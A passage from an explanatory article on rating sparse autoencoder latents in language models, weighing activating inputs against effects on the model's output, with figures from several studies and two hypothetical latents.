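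Each kind of description did better on its own test. For one set of latents from the model Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on the latent's direction passed the output test 56% of the time, compared with 49% for those based on inputs (chance is 33%). For neurons in a Llama model, descriptions based on inputs passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for those based on direction. Descriptions that combined inputs and effects usually did best on both tests.

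The researchers also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| How the two descriptions were related | Latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41 |
| The effects were a more general version of the inputs | 23 |
| Different, but they made sense together, as with "trade war" | 23 |
| No clear relation | 13 |

So for 36 of the 100, the inputs and effects suggested different things. Some of the 13 may have had wrong descriptions, since a wrong description can pass the output test by luck a third of the time. But the 23 cases like "trade war" are hard to dismiss this way, because the two descriptions explain each other.

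Effects can also help with latents that have no activating examples, where a rater who used only such examples would have nothing to go on. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that had never fired on a large collection of text and built new inputs from the tokens most closely linked to their effects. These inputs activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) and 9% of those from the layers of neurons. Most of the successful inputs were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so they provide little evidence about when the latents would fire in ordinary text.

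### Which criteria define a single meaning

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the strongest claim that a latent's effect on the model counts. It lists five criteria researchers have used for calling a unit monosemantic: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role in the model, or cannot be split into smaller components.

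According to the paper, a unit has to meet only two criteria to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. On this account, coherent examples would most naturally count as evidence, and a short label as an aid to understanding.

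Suppose the model uses the recipe latent only to predict units of measurement, such as "grams" and "ml". The latent then has the same effect in recipes and chemistry procedures, so dividing it in two would explain nothing more about the model's output. The latent would be monosemantic if judged by its effect, even though a rater who reads its examples sees two subjects.

Now suppose that strong activations lead later layers to "oven" and weak ones lead them to "beaker". The latent then carries two variables, and splitting it would improve the explanation. Its activating examples are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from reading them whether it is monosemantic.

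The level of detail in the explanation also matters. If the model uses the latent to predict measurements, one variable is enough to explain why it predicts a unit. But a researcher might need to separate recipes from chemistry to explain why it predicts teaspoons in one place and millilitres in another.

Zhang and Wang take a similar view of predictability. They measure how much a label improves predictions of a latent's activity on new text, compared with predictions made without any information:

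$$\text{lift}=\mathbb{E}\left[s(p_{\text{label}},y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[s(p_0,y)\right]$$

Here *y* is what the latent did, *p* is a prediction of it, and *s* scores how close the prediction came. A positive lift is treated as evidence that a latent is monosemantic, but not as proof. The formula doesn't refer to the model's output, so the shuffled latent for "file" would have a large lift.

However, the ICML paper's claim is about monosemanticity, which it treats as separate from human understanding. The claim therefore doesn't show that a latent must have a clear effect to be interpretable. Given this distinction, researchers shouldn't use "monosemantic" and "interpretable" interchangeably, as the JumpReLU study did.

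### Why a rating study might leave effects out

The case against counting a latent's effect is that people can understand what activates a latent without knowing whether the model uses it. A study may therefore measure only that understanding, provided it doesn't present the result as evidence about whether the model uses the latent.

Combining them in one score can hide both answers, as it did for the two river latents with the same total. The two properties may not occur together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues had earlier found a negative correlation between several scores based on inputs and one based on intervening in the model.

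Converting a latent's direction straight into tokens reveals its effects less well in early layers, where much of the computation is still to come. A latent there may act by activating other latents, and the tokens it seems to make more likely may be meaningless. Rating it lower because of those tokens would penalise it for being in an early layer. Lists of tokens also describe some effects poorly, such as keeping track of a word's position in a sentence.

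Tests based on effects can also miss what they should detect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on a normal language model with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values, or allowed to move only a little from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether latents can make precise changes to what the model does, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So adding a test of effects wouldn't necessarily have revealed that the restricted autoencoders' latents had learned little.

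Changing a network's activations can change its output for many reasons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines this in experiments on how models explain their own decisions. The researchers put a cue in the prompt that changed the model's decision. They could recover information about the cue from inside the model, but found no evidence of its causal use that survived their controls. The paper warns that the general disturbance from an intervention can be much larger than the effect of the cue. A large effect from setting a latent to zero is therefore not enough to support its label. Zeroing the latent should also change the predictions its label concerns more than an equally large random change would.

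This is a good reason to test effects carefully, but it doesn't make them irrelevant. A researcher who says that a model wrote something because a latent was active is making a claim about effects, and evidence about inputs alone can't support it. She doesn't need to know what the model does with the latent if she only wants to find passages about recipes.

### A latent the model ignores and one that nobody can describe

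Two hypothetical latents show why this question matters. The first fires on every passage that mentions a Tuesday and on nothing else, but setting it to zero never changes the model's predictions. The second fires on seemingly unrelated passages and makes seemingly unrelated tokens more likely, but setting it to zero makes the model much worse at predicting text. Careful tests have shown that the second latent carries a single variable, but nobody has found a description for it.

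| Standard | Tuesday latent | Jumble latent |
|---|---|---|
| Can people understand what activates it? | Yes | No |
| Can people understand both what activates it and what it does? | No | No |
| Does it meet the ICML paper's two criteria for monosemanticity? | No | Yes, if no further split would improve the explanation |

The Tuesday latent is a success for someone who judges latents only by the inputs that activate them. People could use it to sort documents or monitor what users write about, even if the model doesn't need it. Someone who counts effects on the model would say that the latent captures a fact about the text that the autoencoder happened to find. On this view, it shouldn't be listed among the things the model uses to choose its words, however well its label predicts when it fires.

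Both would call the jumble latent uninterpretable if they require human understanding, so counting effects doesn't always make a latent interpretable when its inputs don't. Sometimes it does, though. If the tokens the latent made more likely had all been closing brackets, a rater could have gone back to the jumble and noticed that every passage contained an unclosed bracket.

The two cases also show why a percentage of interpretable latents can mislead. Suppose people understand 90 of a model's 100 latents, but setting the other ten to zero harms its predictions as much as setting those 90 to zero. A study of inputs could correctly report that 90% of the latents are interpretable, but that figure wouldn't reflect how much the other ten affect the model's predictions.
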